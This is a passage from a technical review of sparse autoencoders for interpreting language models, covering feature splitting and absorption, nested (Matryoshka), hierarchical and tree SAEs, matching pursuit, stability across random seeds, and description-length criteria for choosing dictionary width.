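The meta-SAE leaves almost half of the variance unexplained, and the unexplained share seems to be larger for the Einstein direction. If the six meta-latents (science, fame, Germany, space, electricity and the letter E) were at right angles and the constant vector made no difference, they would account for only about 37% of that direction's squared length.

Part of the remainder may be whatever is specific to Einstein. The meta-SAE has only 2,304 meta-latents for 49,152 latents, so it has to leave out most of what is unique to a single latent. Bart and colleagues suggest that the direction includes the shared parts because the model probably also represents scientists and Germany whenever it represents Einstein, and the sparsest code adds them all through one latent. In absorption, a labrador latent includes the dog direction for the same reason. On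 this reading, the model has a direction for Einstein as well as the more general ones, as the account with several levels predicts.

The remainder could also be error from allowing too few active meta-latents. Allowing more would shrink it, but that wouldn't confirm this explanation, because with 2,304 directions in 768 dimensions, enough active meta-latents could probably reconstruct almost any vector.

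Bart and colleagues also applied the method to a case of splitting by training one meta-SAE on the decoder directions of all eight of their GPT-2 SAEs, which range in width from 768 to 98,304. In the SAE with 24,576 latents, a latent for the word "talk" has one active meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the SAE with 49,152 latents, it splits into seven latents. The one for "talk" as a noun also has a meta-latent for verbs used as nouns, and the one for "talk" at the start of a sentence also has one for imperatives. The one for phrases such as "let's talk about" also has meta-latents for "let's" and for introducing a topic.

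This looks like a parent latent gaining sensible extra parts as it splits, but Bart and colleagues suspect that the parent looks simple largely because of the method. Latents similar to those in the narrow SAEs recur at several widths, so they appear more often in the meta-SAE's training data and are more likely to get a meta-latent of their own. They don't claim to have found the true atoms of the model's computation, and say they wouldn't be surprised if meta-latents were no more atomic than the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same width.

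A direction can always be written as a sum of other directions, and the meta-SAE's training doesn't take into account how the model uses them. The direction for Einstein might contain a German component that later layers use as information about Germany, or it might contain that component only because Einstein appears in texts about Germany, with no later layer using it separately. Testing which is true requires changing the activations or comparing the SAE with concepts that the model is known to use.

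### Splitting on a task with known concepts

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) studies a task for which earlier researchers had already identified the parts of the model that matter. Given "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave the milk to", the model should predict "Anna". Three properties of each prompt matter: the name to predict, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

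They first built a dictionary by hand. For each value of each property, they averaged the model's activations over the prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average. An activation is then approximately

$$\mathbf{x}\approx\bar{\mathbf{x}}+\mathbf{u}_{\text{answer: Anna}}+\mathbf{u}_{\text{repeated: Tom}}+\mathbf{u}_{\text{order: answer first}}$$

To change one property, they subtracted the vector for its current value and added the vector for another. The model's prediction then usually matched its prediction when they swapped in activations from a prompt that had the other value. Agreement was always above 80%, except for edits to the repeated name, where the prediction often changed too little to judge agreement. The model therefore uses the order of the names as a property with two values, and one vector can change it.

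SAEs trained on this task divided the order of the names much more finely. In the input to one attention head, they consistently had ten or more latents for it. Each latent was active on a small set of prompts with the same order. These sets hardly overlapped and had no clear meaning. The SAEs split the order this way even though they could have used the latents for properties they had missed.

When Makelov and colleagues changed the random seed or the training data, they got latents that were more similar than chance would produce, which is evidence against overfitting as the explanation. They also reproduced the effect with artificial activations drawn from two round clouds of points. There, an SAE with enough latents in suitably chosen random directions has a lower loss than one with a single latent for each cloud, regardless of the L1 weight or the amount of data. The extra latents presumably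 help by reconstructing some of the scatter inside each cloud.

This evidence comes closest to showing splits that match nothing the model uses, because the researchers' edits showed that two values are enough. But they caution that the SAE hasn't necessarily failed, since the best sparse description of the model's state might not include the order of the names. The model might also respond to finer differences that the task doesn't reveal. The experiment covers one task in one model, and the researchers did not tune their SAEs exhaustively.

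Removing either of the two names from the same attention head's input changes the model's preference for the right answer by about the same amount, but the SAEs found clear latents for many individual names to be predicted and for very few repeated ones. The vectors for the names to be predicted are slightly longer, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank them, the SAEs found latents for more of the repeated names. A latent's value to the SAE depends on how much of the activation it reconstructs, so a large but unimportant variation can get many latents while a small, important one gets none.

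### Training an SAE on the model's output

If SAEs split activations in ways the model ignores, training them on how the activations affect the model's output should reduce the splitting. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) tried this on GPT-2 Small in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. During training, they replaced the activations with the SAE's output and ran the rest of the model with its weights frozen. The loss combined the change in the model's predicted probabilities with an L1 penalty, and had no term for reconstructing the activations.

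An SAE trained this way might preserve the predictions by causing later layers to compute them differently. A second version therefore also penalized changes to the activations of the later layers. Braun and colleagues compared both with a standard SAE at the same layer, choosing SAEs that harm the model's predictions to a similar degree. All of them had 46,080 latents at the start:

| What the SAE learns to match | Latents active per token | Latents in use | Increase in the model's loss |
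|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The model's output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later layers' activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The SAE in the last row needs about 42% fewer latents than the standard one and harms the model's predictions slightly less. So the standard SAE uses many latents for variation that matters little for predicting the next token. That variation could include finer divisions of concepts the model uses or rare concepts with little effect on the output, and we can't distinguish the two from the counts.

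To measure splitting more directly, Braun and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each decoder direction and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. The SAE trained only on the output averaged 0.166 lower than the standard SAE, and the one that also matched later layers averaged 0.04 lower.

The larger difference is hard to interpret because the SAE trained only on the output reconstructs later layers' activations much worse, and its latents differ considerably between random seeds. It may reproduce the output in a way the model doesn't normally use. The version that also matches later layers is consistent across seeds and follows the model's computation more closely, and its decoder directions are almost as tightly clustered as those of a standard SAE. Most of the clustering therefore remains when training rewards usefulness to the model.

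Cosine similarity is also an imperfect proxy for splitting. Braun and colleagues found that, within each type of SAE, average similarity rose as the number of latents in use fell. We would expect the reverse if high similarity came mainly from larger dictionaries dividing concepts into similar directions.

### Exchanging sibling latents

We can test a split by replacing one sibling latent with the other inside the model. Suppose the latent for "the" in topology is active at strength $f$, with decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_1$, and its sibling for physics has direction $\mathbf{d}_2$. Adding $f(\mathbf{d}_2-\mathbf{d}_1)$ to the activation makes this replacement and leaves whatever the two directions share unchanged. If the model then gives "Lagrangian" a higher probability than "quotient", it uses the difference between the directions.

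Bart and colleagues made a related exchange with cities. GPT-2 Small is poor at writing text about them, so they compared the probabilities it gives to particular words. When the text calls for Tokyo's currency, "Yen" is about 43 times as likely as "Euro", and when it calls for the country, "Japan" is about 330 times as likely as "France". Their wide SAE has one latent for Tokyo and one for Paris, so switching off the first and switching on the second replaces the whole city. With meta-latents, they found a combination that gave Tokyo the French language and the euro but kept it in Japan.

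This suggests that later layers can use a city's language and currency separately from its country, which would be surprising if the Tokyo direction were indivisible. But Bart and colleagues call the test an informal case study. They chose only Tokyo, Paris and Cairo, and did not check how the edits affect the model's other predictions.

A version for split latents would need a comparison with arbitrary divisions. Any two groups of inputs have slightly different average activations, so exchanging those averages will change the predictions a little even if the division is meaningless. Researchers could divide a parent's inputs at random into as many groups as it has children and exchange the groups' average activations too. Only a larger or more specific effect from the real siblings would count as evidence for the split. In the task with two names, exchanging two latents for the same order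 of names should leave the answer almost unchanged, while exchanging latents for different orders should change it.

The exchange could also help separate composites from specific features. If the step from topology to physics is a difference between two topic directions, the same step should work with "a" or "every" in place of "the". If it works only for "the", the model has learned something about that word in those contexts that the sum of the parts doesn't explain.

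## Dictionaries trained to hold several levels of detail

An ordinary SAE tends to lose its general latents because one specific latent can reconstruct the same vector with less activation or fewer active latents. If this is the cause, changing the loss or architecture should preserve general latents. Since early 2025 researchers have tried several such changes, and most do well on the usual tests of splitting and absorption. It is harder to tell whether the general latents they preserve correspond to anything in the model.

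### A loss for every prefix

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. It has the encoder and decoder of an ordinary SAE, but the order of its latents matters. Before training, the researchers choose a set $\mathcal{M}$ of sizes, the largest of which is the full width. The first $m$ latents form a prefix, and for every size $m$ in $\mathcal{M}$ the prefix has to reconstruct the input without the later latents:

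$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x})=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\Big\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d-\sum_{i=1}^{m}f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big\|_2^2+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The last term is a standard auxiliary loss that reduces the number of dead latents. In the main experiments, BatchTopK chooses the active latents once for the whole dictionary, and each prefix uses whichever of them it contains. If $\mathcal{M}$ has only one size, the result is an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

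Suppose a dictionary has eight latents and prefixes of 2, 4 and 8. The model represents "dog", "labrador" and "puppy" by directions at right angles, and a labrador puppy has 2 units of dog, 1 of labrador and 0.5 of puppy. One possible dictionary has a dog latent in position 1, a labrador latent in position 3 and a puppy latent in position 5. In another, absorption has occurred, so the dog latent is silent on labradors and the labrador latent adds both the dog and the labrador parts. Ignoring the constant vector, these are the squared errors on the puppy:

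| Latents used | Separate latents | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 | 1.25 | 5.25 |
| First 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 5.5 |

An ordinary SAE's reconstruction error depends only on the third row, where the two dictionaries are equal. The sparsity penalty then favors absorption, which needs two active latents instead of three. With absorption, the nested loss is 4 higher on this input, while an L1 penalty with $\lambda=0.2$ would be only about 0.15 lower.

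The nested loss discourages absorption only if the general latent is in a smaller prefix than the specific one. If the dog latent were in position 5 and the labrador latent in position 6, both would be missing from the first two prefixes, and the loss would not discourage absorption.

A small prefix also mixes concepts when it has too few latents to represent them separately, as any narrow SAE does, and the amount of mixing depends on the prefix sizes. In the earlier example of hedging, where a fifth of dogs are labradors and all strengths are 1, the best single latent pointed along dog plus 0.24 of labrador. With prefixes of 1 and 2 latents and no sparsity penalty, the labrador coefficient falls to 0.12, because the loss on the larger prefix penalizes the mixture on dogs that aren't labradors. With five prefixes, it is about 0.05 if the labrador latent is already in the second prefix and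 0.19 if it appears only in the last.

### Results on Gemma 2 and smaller models

Bussmann and colleagues first tested Matryoshka SAEs on artificial data with 20 concepts arranged in a tree. An ordinary SAE's parent latents did not activate when their children did, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the true directions with small errors. They then trained SAEs on a four-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as Lily. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the latent for female words no longer activated on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a latent for "Lily", but its general latent for female words still activated on the name.

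The main test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 65,536 latents, with prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The researchers trained them on 500 million tokens. At an L0 of 40, they compare with BatchTopK SAEs as follows:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed for each first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

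The loss of two percentage points in reconstruction is about what we would expect, since the ordinary SAE is free to split and absorb features. Putting the reconstructions back into the language model worsened its predictions about equally with both designs at the larger values of L0. The Matryoshka SAEs were also considerably better at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier, such as the one between being a nurse and being female.

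Composite latents also became less common, as measured indirectly by training a second SAE on the decoder directions. For dictionaries with 36,864 latents, the second SAE explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42% in the Matryoshka directions. As width increased from about 4,000 to 16,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs held steady or improved on almost all measures, while other designs often got worse.

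Training with five prefixes took about 50% longer. Another drawback is that the general latents take up much of L0. In the dictionary with 36,864 latents, the first 2,304 (a sixteenth of the total) accounted for 22 of the 32 latents active on an average token, which left about ten for all the finer detail.

The method showed no clear advantage on models trained only to play chess or Othello, where researchers know which facts about the board an SAE should find. It did about as well as other designs at low L0 and slightly worse at high L0. Bussmann and colleagues point out that the chess model's activation vectors have only 512 entries, so a high L0 is a large fraction of its capacity. Another possible reason is that the test concerned board facts rather than general categories with specific cases beneath them, so nested training had less to protect.

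According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nested training also doesn't guarantee that SAEs will find the same useful latents across training runs or values of L0, which a canonical set of units would require.

### A small dictionary under each general latent

A Matryoshka SAE keeps general and specific latents but doesn't record which belongs to which. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues built the relation into the architecture in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. Their hierarchical SAE (H-SAE) has a top-level dictionary, and each latent in it has its own small dictionary of sublatents:

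$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\sum_{j\in K(\mathbf{x})}\Big(z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j+U_j\,\mathrm{SAE}_j(V_j\,\mathbf{x})\Big)$$

$K(\mathbf{x})$ contains the 32 most active top-level latents, and $z_j$ is the activation of latent $j$. The matrix $V_j$ projects the activation vector into a space of four or eight dimensions, where $\mathrm{SAE}_j$ activates one sublatent, and $U_j$ maps the result back. A sublatent for corgis can therefore be active only when the dog latent is active. The loss also includes the top level's own reconstruction error, with a weight of 0.1, so that the general latents do more than switch on their sublatents.

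Park and colleagues described offsets between general and specific concepts at the output layer. The design assumes that these offsets also exist at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, where Muchane and colleagues trained their main SAEs, and that the offsets for one general concept lie in a small subspace. It also assumes that the sublatents of one parent are mutually exclusive. A labrador puppy would need two sublatents of "dog", one for its breed and one for its age, so a different top-level latent has to represent one of these properties or the SAE leaves it out.

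The SAEs were trained on a billion activation vectors from Wikipedia articles in many languages. One H-SAE had about 16,000 top-level latents with 16 sublatents each, or roughly 260,000 sublatents. A latent for marriage had sublatents for divorce, engagement and marriage itself, and one for airports had a sublatent for airports in the United States. The sublatents add little computation, because the SAE computes the sublatents of only 32 top-level latents on each input.

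The H-SAEs reconstructed the activations better than TopK SAEs with the same number of top-level latents. However, the H-SAEs can have 64 latents active at once, 32 at each level, while the TopK SAEs can have only 32. Some of the improvement must come from this difference. A comparison with a TopK SAE at an L0 of 64 would show how much the hierarchy contributes.

Absorption on the first-letter task was lower than in the TopK SAEs and rose more slowly with width, partly because, by construction, a sublatent can't stop its own parent from firing. Absorption can still occur between two top-level latents.

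Muchane and colleagues also checked whether the H-SAE duplicates latents across languages. They had a language model translate 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, and compared the eight most active latents on the last token of each version. English and French versions shared on average 3.8 of the eight latents in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the TopK SAE. For French and Spanish, the figures were 5.1 and 4.4. The overlap was higher in the H-SAE for all six language pairs, but the improvement was modest.

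### Learned links between parents and children

In the H-SAE, every general latent gets the same number of children. Cao and colleagues instead let training decide how many children each parent has in *Tree SAE*. They divide the latents into two or four levels and assign each latent a parent at a lower-numbered level, or none. If $p(i)$ is the parent of latent $i$, the latent's final activation is

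$$f_i^*(\mathbf{x})=\begin{cases}f_i(\mathbf{x}) & \text{if } f^*_{p(i)}(\mathbf{x})>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and a latent without a parent keeps its ordinary activation. The loss is the same sum of reconstruction errors as in a Matryoshka SAE, with one term for each level.

A fixed tree would leave many latents under parents that are rarely active. The method therefore periodically moves latents that have been inactive for 10 million tokens to parents with a large accumulated error per existing child. Halfway through training, it frees the remaining dead latents from their parents. In one SAE with four levels, this reduced dead latents at the third level from 8% to almost none. Cao and colleagues still list having more dead latents than other designs as a limitation.

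Requiring a child latent to be active only when its parent is active doesn't ensure that their meanings are related. Cao and colleagues found a latent with no clear meaning that was active on 20% of tokens and covered nearly all the activity of many other latents. A family graph based on activations would have the same problem. In another case, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so it covered the latent for those words.

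They therefore added a second condition, based on a linear probe trained to recognize the tokens on which the child is active. They treated the probe's direction as the child's true concept. A pair counted as hierarchical only if the decoder directions of both parent and child were among the five in the dictionary most similar to the probe's direction. A much larger share of pairs met this condition in Tree SAEs than in TopK, Matryoshka or matching pursuit SAEs. This is evidence that the links are coherent, but the probe was trained on the child latent's own activations, so the result can't show that the child matches a concept the model uses.

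The main experiments used SAEs with 24,576 latents for layer 5 of GPT-2 Small and values of L0 from 32 to 80. Tree SAEs scored about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting and slightly worse on composition, but reconstructed the activations better than both Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs were better than Matryoshka SAEs at avoiding absorption and splitting with about 6,000 latents, and similar with about 49,000. Latents with the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, so they mostly cover different parts of the parent's inputs.

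### Picking latents one after another

Costa, Fel and colleagues changed the encoder in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025). Their MP-SAE uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses latents one at a time. It starts with the residual $\mathbf{r}_0$, the activation vector minus the constant vector. At step $t$ it picks the latent whose direction fits the residual best and subtracts that latent's contribution:

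$$j_t=\arg\max_j\;\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\mathbf{r}_t,\qquad \mathbf{r}_{t+1}=\mathbf{r}_t-(\mathbf{d}_{j_t}\cdot\mathbf{r}_t)\,\mathbf{d}_{j_t}$$

The new residual is at right angles to the latent just picked, though not necessarily to earlier ones. Each step reduces the squared error by the square of the latent's activation. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that other SAEs don't guarantee this steady reduction. A researcher can also run more or fewer steps after training, whereas an SAE trained for a fixed L0 often gets worse when L0 changes.

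The method assumes that parent and child directions are at right angles, while sibling directions may overlap. Suppose the labrador and poodle directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and both are at right angles to dog. On an input with 2 units of dog and 1 of labrador, the first step picks dog and the second picks labrador. Removing the labrador part lowers the poodle latent's score from 0.5 to 0. An encoder that computes every latent at once has to suppress the 0.5 with a threshold or a negative weight.

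Costa and colleagues tested several SAE designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, on artificial trees of concepts. Only the MP-SAE preserved both the overlap between sibling concepts and the separation between levels. In a vision-language model, the MP-SAE also recovered features shared between images and text that the other SAEs did not.

The language-model results are less favourable. In the GPT-2 comparison by Cao and colleagues, the MP-SAE had the best reconstruction but was much worse than a plain TopK SAE on absorption and splitting. A possible reason is that picking the best match first favours absorbing latents. If the dictionary has a dog latent and a labrador latent that includes the dog part, the labrador example above scores 2 on the dog latent and 2.24 on the labrador latent. The algorithm picks the labrador latent, which accounts for the whole input, so the dog latent does not fire.

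An MP-SAE is also the kind of iterative solver that Bricken and colleagues avoided because they feared it would extract information that the model can't use. Costa and colleagues regard this ability as an advantage, because they think a single linear step can't extract some of what a network represents. Good reconstruction doesn't show whether later layers can use such information.

### Nested training in Gemma Scope 2

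In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, the successor to the SAE collection by Lieberum and colleagues. It covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The SAEs have about 16,000 to a million latents and use JumpReLU with nested training (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*).

This is the largest use of Matryoshka training so far, but it adds little evidence about splitting. Google DeepMind claims on its product page that nested training helps SAEs detect more useful concepts and resolves flaws. The paper evaluates reconstruction, how often latents are active and how well a language model can explain them. The only reported effect of the nested loss is that early latents are active much more often than late ones, although latents aren't strictly ordered by frequency. McDougall and colleagues list whether Matryoshka SAEs help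 resolve feature splitting as an open problem.

Another of their choices may work against the most general latents. They penalized latents that are active very often, and found that a strong penalty eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. This removes the very frequent latents that nobody can interpret. But if a model represents a property present on a fifth of tokens, no single latent in such an SAE can cover it, so the SAE has to divide the property among several latents or represent it only in part.

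### What a surviving general latent shows

The first-letter results are the best evidence that nested training preserves information present in the model. Researchers train a probe to predict the first letter from Gemma 2's activations without using the SAE, so the activations are known to contain that information. A Matryoshka SAE with a single latent for a letter represents this information more closely.

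Most latents have no such independent check, and the loss would produce general latents whether or not the model has general features. A small prefix with room for only one weekday latent will learn something close to the average of the seven days, like the narrow GPT-2 SAE with its weekday latent, even if the model has no separate direction for "weekday". Later latents will then supply the differences between the days. The dictionary will have a parent and seven children, with no absorption, although the model has only seven vectors. The H-SAE and the Tree SAE could build the same hierarchy.

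Researchers could test for this by training a Matryoshka SAE on a network with shuffled weights, as Bricken and colleagues did with an ordinary SAE, and counting how many sensible hierarchies it finds. They could also change the general latent's activation in the real model and check whether this changes the predictions for all seven days in the same way.

A latent's position in the dictionary isn't a reliable sign of its generality either. A latent moves into an early prefix if it reduces the error a lot, which depends on how often it is active and how much it contributes each time. "Mollusc" is more general than "Monday" but much rarer, so its latent could easily land in the last group with the latents for squid and snails, where the nested loss doesn't protect it.

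In the main Gemma 2 SAEs, the last of the five groups holds 34,816 latents, 53% of the dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues compared these SAEs with versions that had three groups, where the last holds 63%, and ten groups, where it holds 37%. The version with three groups had more absorption but harmed the model's predictions less. The version with ten had slightly less absorption, but it harmed predictions significantly more and its latents were harder to explain. Choosing the prefix sizes at random during training made little difference to most scores. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the exact number of groups isn't critical and that five is a reasonable compromise. These comparisons use average scores, so the general latents could still differ between sets of prefix sizes.

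## Whether any dictionary size is canonical and how a size is chosen

Researchers using nested training still have to choose the full width and the size of each prefix. The choice would be easy if some width gave the units that the model uses. Leask and colleagues call such units canonical and define them by three properties. The set must be unique, with no equally good alternative, and complete, with nothing necessary left out. Each unit must also be atomic, which means it can't be divided into simpler ones. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single SAE width is likely to provide such a set, but the evidence is stronger against some of these properties than others.

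### Missing information and divisible latents

The evidence against completeness is strong for the dictionaries that researchers have tested. Stitching showed that a narrow SAE lacks information that a wider one has, and the same happened at every doubling Leask and colleagues tried. This can't rule out a complete dictionary at some greater width. For that we have to look at how the reconstruction error shrinks. In their survey, Shi and colleagues report a formula fitted to SAEs for layer 20 of the Gemma 2 model with about 9 billion parameters. It gives the share of variance that an SAE of width $m$ leaves unexplained:

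$$0.186+2.708\,m^{-0.317}$$

The formula gives an error of about 31% at 16,384 latents and 22% at a million, and the error never falls below 18.6%. If the formula holds beyond the widths used to fit it, no SAE of this kind can be complete. But the 18.6% minimum is an extrapolation, and it may represent activity that isn't sparse, which rarely active latents wouldn't capture. In that case, a dictionary could include every sparse concept in the model and still have a large error.

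The evidence against atomic latents depends more on the method. Meta-SAEs divided many GPT-2 latents into sensible parts, but a meta-SAE takes only decoder directions as input, and any direction can be written as a sum of others. The parts also don't always identify the original latent. Leask and colleagues list a latent for the Android operating system whose parts are mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The same three parts would describe Apple's iOS equally well, so whatever distinguishes Android is either in the strengths of the parts or missing from the decomposition.

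### Latents that change with the random seed

SAEs trained from different random seeds can learn different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other SAE. Only 30% of latents were shared between SAEs with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% between SAEs with about 32,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M. The shared fraction fell as they widened the SAEs.

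This is strong evidence against uniqueness for wide TopK SAEs, but it doesn't apply equally to all designs. The 94% match rate that Leask and colleagues found for GPT-2 came from narrower SAEs with an L1 penalty, and from a looser test that compared only decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds.

 

A larger experiment suggests that the latents that vary with the seed are mostly the less important ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half reappeared in at least 95% of them, and about 10% in at most 5%. Switching off stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than switching off four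 times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Training for longer reduced their share to about 8% but no further.

The unstable latents of different runs also occupied much the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial concepts in 32 dimensions, 20 of which had directions in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but the latents for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. With so many directions in one plane, many different sets of latents cover it about equally well, and the seed determines which set the SAE learns. The same could happen with a concept that varies around a circle, which two SAEs could each divide into ten arcs with different boundaries. The plane or the circle may be unique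 even though the latents aren't. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable latent.

Even with a fixed dictionary, an activation vector can have more than one sparse description. Suppose the dictionary has latents for two perpendicular unit vectors, $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, and a third for $(\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v})/\sqrt{2}$. The vector $2\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$ is the sum of the first two latents at activations 2 and 1, but also of the first and third at 1 and 1.41. Both descriptions are exact and use two latents, so a TopK SAE with $k=2$ would have the same reconstruction loss with either. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out more generally that several sparse codes can represent an activation vector equally well, and that learning the dictionary complicates matters further.

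Widening a dictionary seems to make it more complete but its latents less reproducible across seeds. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local optima of the SAE loss. In Dorrell's analysis, these local optima disappear only at widths where the optimal dictionary has a latent for nearly every activation vector, so a dictionary wide enough to be unique might be useless.

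### Choosing a width for a purpose

Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several widths and keep the one that suits the task. For example, someone who wants to detect questions about medication doses could label some texts, measure how well one or a few latents pick out those questions at each width, and choose the best width. This settles the choice without any claim about the model's true units. But someone with labelled texts can also train a probe directly, so the SAE has to offer something more, such as showing which related concepts the model represents. A researcher exploring a model without a particular concept in mind has no such score. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't determine the right size for a task.

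Another reply, made by Bricken and colleagues, is that a coarse dictionary can faithfully summarize a finer one. Peng and colleagues' finding that most latents in narrow dictionaries persist in wider ones gives this some support. But because of hedging, a narrow dictionary could be adequate for detection and still be misleading for intervention. For example, a narrow SAE's dog latent also contains some of the labrador direction. It may still detect dogs well, but adding its direction to the model's activations would also push the model towards labradors.

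A third possibility is to choose the width by a criterion that isn't part of the training loss. The best-developed proposal is description length.

### Counting the bits in a description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, point out that optimizing only for reconstruction and sparsity favours extremely wide and sparse SAEs. They instead treat an SAE as a way of sending activation vectors to someone who already has the decoder. For each active latent, the sender has to say which latent it is and how strongly it is active. Naming one of $m$ latents takes $\log_2 m$ bits, so if each strength takes $B$ bits, the message for an average vector takes at most about

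$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 m)$$

bits. Each doubling of the width adds one bit to every name. Going from 24,576 latents to 49,152 with $B=7$ therefore shortens the message only if L0 falls by more than about 4%, for example from 43 to 41. Among SAEs that reconstruct the activations within a chosen tolerance, Ayonrinde and colleagues prefer the one with the shortest messages.

For an SAE on GPT-2 Small with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation vector's 768 numbers directly, at 7 bits each, would take 5,376. Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, where only one latent is active at a time. They calculate 13,993 bits for it, but their own formula gives about 2,006, because they multiplied the 1,999 bits that identify the active latent by the 7 bits for its strength instead of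 adding them. The SAE's message is still shorter after this correction, but by a much smaller margin.

A dictionary with one latent for every possible input sequence would include sequences that never occur. A dictionary with one latent for each of 300 million training vectors would need only about 35 bits per message, far fewer than the SAE, but most of its description length would be in the decoder, which contains every vector in full. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the decoder because the bits it adds per token become negligible as the data grow, but that isn't true if the dictionary grows with the data. The description-length criterion therefore rules out one latent per input only if it includes the decoder. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), which uses description length to compare dictionaries for vision models, includes both the decoder and the part of each vector that the dictionary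 fails to reconstruct.

### Two concepts that occur together

Description length can also be used to decide whether a composite latent is worthwhile. Suppose blue and square are each present on 10% of inputs and always at the same strength, so the message only has to say whether each latent is active. For a latent active on a fraction $p$ of inputs, this takes on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

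bits. Two separate latents cost $2H(0.1)=0.938$ bits per input. If the SAE adds a composite latent for blue squares and silences the other two on them, the message has to cover three latents, but each of the original two is active less often. The result depends on how often the concepts occur together:

| Inputs with both concepts | Correlation | Bits with separate latents | Bits with a composite |
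|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% (chance) | 0 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 1.9% | 0.1 | 0.938 | 0.947 |
| 2.8% | 0.2 | 0.938 | 0.931 |
| 4.6% | 0.4 | 0.938 | 0.875 |

The composite always lowers L0, so a sparsity penalty would favor it in every row. But it shortens the message only if the two concepts occur together on more than about 2.5% of inputs, which is 2.5 times the chance rate. For rarer concepts, the break-even point approaches 2.7 times the chance rate. In this case, minimizing description length prevents splitting that sparsity alone would encourage.

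The protection is weaker when the concepts vary in strength. If blue and square always have the same strength, and that strength takes 7 bits to send, using separate latents means sending it twice. A composite latent saves 7 bits each time the concepts occur together, which shortens the message even if they occur independently. If their strengths vary separately, one composite latent can't represent both accurately, and the error may exceed the tolerance.

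The criterion also does not protect general latents in an ordinary SAE. If dogs are present on 10% of inputs and a fifth of them are labradors, a dog latent and a labrador latent that both respond to labradors take 0.610 bits to encode. With absorption, where the dog latent is silent on labradors, they take 0.544 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that a hierarchical code can send the labrador latent's state only when the dog latent is active, which requires 0.541 bits, slightly less than with absorption.

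### What description length can settle

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the criterion on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with different widths and L0 values and compared those with the same reconstruction error. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits, while wide ones with a low L0 learned something close to whole digits from the training set. The SAE that gave the shortest description was between these extremes, and its latents resembled pen strokes that several digits could share. The result is encouraging, but handwritten digits are a much easier case than language models, where nobody knows what the equivalent of a stroke would be.

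We can make a rough estimate for the GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues. Their errors differ, so a fair comparison has to include the cost of correcting each reconstruction to the same accuracy. If the error is spread evenly over $n$ dimensions and behaves like Gaussian noise, halving the squared error saves $n/2$ bits. The table uses the reported errors and values of L0, with 7 bits for each strength:

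| Width | Bits for the latents | Total compared with width 768, error in 768 dimensions | Total compared with width 768, error in 384 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 584 | 0 | 0 |
| 3,072 | 788 | +3 | +103 |
| 12,288 | 904 | −25 | +148 |
| 49,152 | 958 | −75 | +149 |
| 98,304 | 1,035 | −30 | +211 |

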